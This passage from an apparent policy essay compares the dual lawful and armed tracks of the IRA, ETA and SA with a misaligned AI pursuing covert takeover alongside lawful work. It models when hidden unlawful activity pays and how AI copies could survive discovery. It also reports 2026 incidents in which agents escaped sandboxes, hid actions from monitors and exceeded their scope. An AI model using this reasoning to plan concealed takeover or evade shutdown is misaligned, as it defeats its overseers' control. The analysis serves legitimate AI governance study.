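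The German government also acted against only one wing when it banned the SA on 13 April 1932. Eleven days later the Nazi party, still lawful, won 36 per cent of the vote in Prussia and became the largest party in the state parliament. The ban harmed the party less than it harmed Wilhelm Groener, the minister responsible for it. Because Germany's peace treaty limited its army to 100,000 men, some generals saw the SA as a useful reserve. They turned against Groener, who resigned as defence minister in May, and Papen lifted the ban in June.

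### Spain's attempt to end both

Spain came much closer to imposing a shared fate. In the late 1990s Baltasar Garzón, an investigating judge at the National Court, argued that ETA controlled the entire radical Basque movement, including its newspapers, youth groups and political organisations. On this view the gunmen were only the armed wing of a larger body. Duhart argues that this theory made it easier to prosecute the other organisations without evidence of concrete ties to the gunmen.

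In 2002, 95 per cent of deputies in the Spanish parliament voted for a law that allowed courts to ban parties for supporting terrorism. Batasuna refused to condemn an ETA killing that year, and Spanish judges banned the party in 2003. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2009.

Even this did not end the lawful track. When police shut the newspaper *Egin* in 1998, its supporters had a replacement on sale within days. After the ban, Batasuna's politicians and voters kept trying to form new parties, but the ban made it harder for them to negotiate. During ETA's 2006 ceasefire, a judge prohibited Batasuna's demonstrations and ordered police to stop a press conference at which it planned to present its peace strategy. ETA asked, "With whom must we negotiate? The National Court?"

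Duhart thinks a broad ban may prolong violence at first but help to end it later, because it gives politicians a reason to abandon the armed allies who got their party banned. In 2011 Batasuna's former leaders announced a new party, Sortu, which rejected violence, and the Constitutional Court allowed it the following year. ETA dissolved in 2018, but police action had already weakened it badly, so the ban does not fully explain its end.

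### When a second track is worth having

A simple model shows how much a shared fate matters. Suppose that each track would succeed with probability p if nobody discovered it. The authorities discover each track with probability d, independently of the other and before it pays off. An actor with one track then succeeds with probability

(1 − d) × p

If there are two separate tracks, the actor fails only when both fail, so the chance of success is

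1 − [1 − (1 − d) × p]²

With a shared fate, both tracks must stay hidden and at least one of them must then work. The chance of this is

(1 − d)² × [1 − (1 − p)²]

The table gives the results when each undiscovered track has a 20 per cent chance of success.

| Chance that the authorities discover a track | One track | Two separate tracks | Two tracks with a shared fate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 per cent | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
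| 50 per cent | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Separate tracks are always better than one. With a shared fate, the second track adds another way to win but also another way to lose everything. It helps only if

(1 − d)² × p × (2 − p) > (1 − d) × p

because 1 − (1 − p)² equals p × (2 − p). Dividing both sides by (1 − d) × p leaves (1 − d) × (2 − p) > 1, which rearranges to

d < (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p)

For p = 0.2 the threshold is about 44 per cent. It never exceeds 50 per cent, so if discovery is more likely than not, adding a second track of equal quality always makes things worse when exposing one track ends both.

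The two tracks need not be equally promising. Let L be the lawful track's chance of success, U the unlawful track's, and e the chance that the authorities discover the unlawful one. An actor already on the lawful track gains by adding the unlawful one, under a shared fate, only if

e < U × (1 − L) ÷ (L + U − L × U)

The lawful track's own risk of discovery doesn't affect whether to add an unlawful track, because the actor bears that risk either way. If the lawful track has a 40 per cent chance of success and the unlawful one 10 per cent, adding the unlawful one makes sense only if its risk of discovery is below 13 per cent. If the lawful track has only a 2 per cent chance, the limit rises to 83 per cent. The risk of losing both tracks therefore deters an actor with good lawful prospects much more than one with almost none.

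The deterrent also weakens quickly if the authorities sometimes spare the other track. Suppose, in the table's second row, that discovering one track ends the other only with probability c. The chance of success becomes 0.09 + 0.1 × (1 − c), which is higher than a single track's 0.10 whenever c is below 0.9. If a developer shuts down both tracks after four out of five discoveries, the AI is still better off with two.

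These calculations leave out the harm of failure, although an actor that loses its freedom or its existence may be worse off than one that never tried. They also ignore any help one track gives the other, such as money or a plausible reason to be somewhere. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since investigators who find one plot usually start looking for more, and copies of an AI may share the flaw that leads to their discovery. Finally, Sinn Féin's lawful track was public and had little left to discover, whereas an AI's lawful work might look equally innocent until somebody learned its purpose.

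### Stopping an AI without a trial

For an AI, exposing one track seems likely to end both. Garzón needed a legal theory to treat a newspaper and a gunman as parts of one organisation, whereas an AI's copies run on the same weights, so misconduct by one is direct evidence about the rest. A developer can stop or retrain all the copies it runs without a trial, and the AI cannot appeal to the Strasbourg court. Britain spared Sinn Féin because officials hoped that the politicians would restrain the fighters. A developer has no such reason to spare the copies doing lawful work, because they are not a moderate faction that it could strengthen.

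Developers acted more mildly in 2026 than this reasoning suggests. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on models that OpenAI intended to release. The company used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller runs and work on customer-facing products continued.

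A second pause followed in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents' unexpected approaches to government websites, whereas The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

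During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

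In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers could use its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November. Anthropic had disclosed in August that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. This did not delay the company for long, since it still finished new models by October.

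These responses were quick and needed no court approval, but they were narrow. OpenAI's customer-facing work continued even though copies of a model already on the market had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The repairs OpenAI described in October dealt mainly with containment, which does not change a model's goals. If the agents had been pursuing a long-term plan, its commercial side would mostly have survived the discovery of its unlawful side.

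Developers may not be as lenient towards a real bid for power. The agents in July seem to have been trying to pass a test, and a company that thinks its agents cheated on a test has good reason to fix the test and carry on. No developer has yet had to decide what to do with a profitable model after finding clear evidence that it was planning a takeover.

### Why part of an AI might survive discovery

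A developer can stop only the copies it controls. If somebody has stolen a model's weights, or the developer has published them, other people can run the model on their own computers. ETA had a similar advantage for years because its leaders could live across the border in France. It lost much of this protection when French police began to cooperate closely with Spain in the 1980s. Stopping every copy of a widely distributed model would require similar cooperation from a large number of computer owners in many countries.

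Copies beyond the developer's reach would, however, have trouble continuing the lawful track. Customers would stop trusting the model and officials would stop consulting it, at least once they knew they were dealing with it. Discovery might therefore end the AI's lawful positions but leave some of its unlawful activity in place, the opposite of what usually happened to the movements.

A company that earns most of its income from one model could end up protecting the lawful copies, because it would be tempted to treat the misconduct as a fault in the test or the network. The temptation is stronger when customers can switch to a competitor, but a government can then also order a withdrawal more easily.

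Rivalry between states may be the hardest obstacle. A government that believed a hostile power was ahead in AI might keep using a suspect model in its armed forces or intelligence services, perhaps with extra safeguards. The German generals made a similar choice in 1932, when they valued the SA's manpower more than they feared its aims. Two years later, Röhm's ambition to absorb the army showed how badly they had misjudged the risk. A government could reduce the pressure to keep using a suspect model by having an older or independently developed one ready to replace it.

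### Trading arms for office

Britain and the IRA eventually found a bargain that both preferred to more fighting, and they carried it out in small steps. Sinn Féin's ministers took office in December 1999, before the IRA had given up any weapons. The British government suspended the new institutions in February 2000 and restored them in May, after the IRA promised to put its arms beyond use. The IRA began doing so in October 2001, and an independent commission confirmed in September 2005 that it had finished. Martin McGuinness became deputy first minister in May 2007, after another long suspension.

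Each side could withhold its next step if the other failed to deliver. The commission watched the IRA destroy its weapons, so unionists did not have to take the IRA's word for it. Early release for prisoners was also conditional. Duhart explains that they could apply after serving a third of their sentences, and that the scheme did not cover dissidents convicted later.

Sinn Féin also let former IRA members move into political and media work, as Fortier observes in *The Overlooked Role of Political Parties in Violent Conflict*. Lawful parties elsewhere helped end violence by turning against it. In Quebec, the parliamentary independence movement worked with the authorities to isolate the Front de libération du Québec, a violent separatist group. An AI's lawful copies might likewise report the unlawful ones, but they would gain little if the developer then shut down every copy with the same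 weights.

An AI would find it difficult to offer to disarm, as the IRA did. Inspectors can count rifles and watch someone pour concrete over them. An AI's most dangerous asset is its own ability, which it could give up convincingly only by letting its developer retrain it or switch it off. A hidden AI would also first have to admit that its goals conflicted with its developer's, so making the offer might amount to discovery. The IRA could hold secret talks because the British government already knew it existed, and its negotiators could go home if the talks failed.

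### Why AI and humanity might fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers what would happen if the conflict were already in the open. He focuses on AIs of roughly human-level power, since much weaker ones would pose little threat and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. He uses a model of war associated with the political scientist James Fearon, in which two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. If they fight, the winner gets everything the fighting has not destroyed.

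If one side has a chance w of winning and war destroys a share k of the resources, that side can expect w × (1 − k) from fighting and its opponent (1 − w) × (1 − k). These add up to 1 − k, so peace leaves an extra k to divide, and some split is better for both than war. In Goldstein's example, the sides are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the resources. Each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

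The bargain can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose, to extend the example, that each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody has fought this kind of war before, AI abilities are hard to measure, and AIs and people may reason differently from the same evidence. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. AISI's mistaken prediction about its Zero Energy range suggests that even specialists can misjudge what a model will be able to do a few months later.

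Shifts in power cause a different problem, which remains even if both sides know the odds. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms once it has. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1, and humanity would have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war in the first but only 10 per cent in the second. War would destroy a fifth of the resources in each round, and whoever won an early war would also take what was left in the second. Fighting at once gives humanity an expected 0.76 per round, or 1.52 in all. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 in the first round and 0.28 in the second, because the AI would by then insist on at least the 0.72 it could expect from fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humanity, less than fighting at once, even if the AI surrenders everything in the first round.

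If its chance fell only to 80 per cent, humanity could hope for up to 1.84 from peace, and a deal would be possible. Sudden jumps are therefore more dangerous than gradual change, which is one reason Goldstein wants to cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit AIs' ability to improve AI systems.

He also thinks an off-switch would be unusually hard to bargain over, because whoever controls it gains power over every later bargain. An AI that accepted one would have to trust humans not to switch it off as soon as it became inconvenient. The staged exchange in Northern Ireland worked partly because neither side gave up all its means of protection at once, but there is no obvious way to hand over a working off-switch in stages.

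War might also be harder to contain once it started. Human enemies have sometimes limited their wars by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein models this as a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each side receives 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one side chooses total war, it receives 0.3 and the other receives nothing. Limited war is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it too.

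Shared boundaries help to create that confidence, but an AI may have no civilians, cities or territory to protect in return for sparing ours, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests deliberately creating similarities, for example by separating military from civilian AIs or granting AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He would also consider letting AIs take part in democratic institutions.

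Some of these remedies could make other parts of the problem worse. A territory with its own computers would give AIs a boundary to defend, but also a base from which to grow stronger. A cap on capabilities would work only if rival companies and governments accepted it. Goldstein suggests building AIs with varied designs so that they find it hard to unite, but this could leave humanity negotiating with many AIs, none of which can speak for the rest, a difficulty Spain faced with Batasuna and ETA.

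### Contracts and property as a route to peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose building trust through ordinary trade. Under current law, they argue, an AI is its developer's property, and a developer whose AI shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the other side does, each side does best by attacking, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack.

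Threatening the AI with further punishment would add little, because it already expects its developer to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would be enough by itself, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable, and would lose as much from it as the AI gained. They recommend giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have.

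No contract could directly prevent a takeover, because after a successful one nobody would be left to enforce it in court. Peace would come from a long series of small exchanges. In one example, people give an AI computing power to use for its own goals, and the AI gives them a cure for a deadly cancer. Both sides gain from each exchange, so both have something to lose by fighting.

How much they have to lose depends on how long they expect trade to last. If trade is worth g a year to an AI and has a probability r of continuing each year, its expected total value is

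g ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose that trade is worth 5 a year to an AI and an attempted takeover has an expected value of 50. If trade has a 95 per cent chance of continuing each year, it is worth 100 in total, and the AI should keep trading. At 85 per cent it is worth only about 33, and the AI should attack. Private-law rights would therefore do little to deter a model from attacking if it expected its developer to retire it within months, unless it cared about what its property could achieve after its retirement.

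The proposal also needs people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving them the less valuable work and spending its own time on the more valuable work. This shows that trade could remain profitable, but not that it would remain more profitable than seizing the land, energy and factories that people use. They accept that conflict could still arise in many ways even if AIs had private-law rights.

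Others would go further and give AIs broad legal freedom, including control over their own labour. They argue that the first misaligned agents will probably be too weak to take over the world, but will know that their developers can modify or delete them at any time. These agents would then try to escape or hide their goals unless the law gave them a better option. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could earn money and buy them openly, and theft would put its business at risk. An AI whose goals already matched ours could give its income to people, so little would be lost if alignment turned out to be easy. Supporters of this policy would keep safeguards in place alongside legal freedom.

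The strongest objection is that an AI which gains something by owning property may gain still more by also committing crimes it can hide. Whatever the law is, a ruthless agent will look for profitable ways to break it. Human societies can manage with fairly light policing because most people, including most police officers and judges, care what others think of them. An AI might not care, and neither might the AIs that people employed to police it.

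Supporters reply that companies and states often behave selfishly, yet institutions keep much of their conduct within bounds by rewarding cooperation. Crime is also a poor strategy for anyone likely to be caught. This is a fair point about agents of roughly human ability in a world that people still control. It is less reassuring once AIs do most of the work and hold most of the wealth, because people would have less to offer them and less power to punish them.

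In the hedging model, raising an AI's chance of reaching its goals lawfully from 2 to 40 per cent lowered the tolerable risk of discovery from 83 to 13 per cent, but only because discovery also ended the AI's lawful track. If an AI could keep its property and contracts after somebody exposed its crimes, better lawful prospects would not deter it in this way, and it could spend its lawful earnings on the crimes. For legal freedom to discourage an unlawful track, a law that gave AIs property would therefore also have to let courts take it away quickly, including property an AI had placed with a human proxy or a company.
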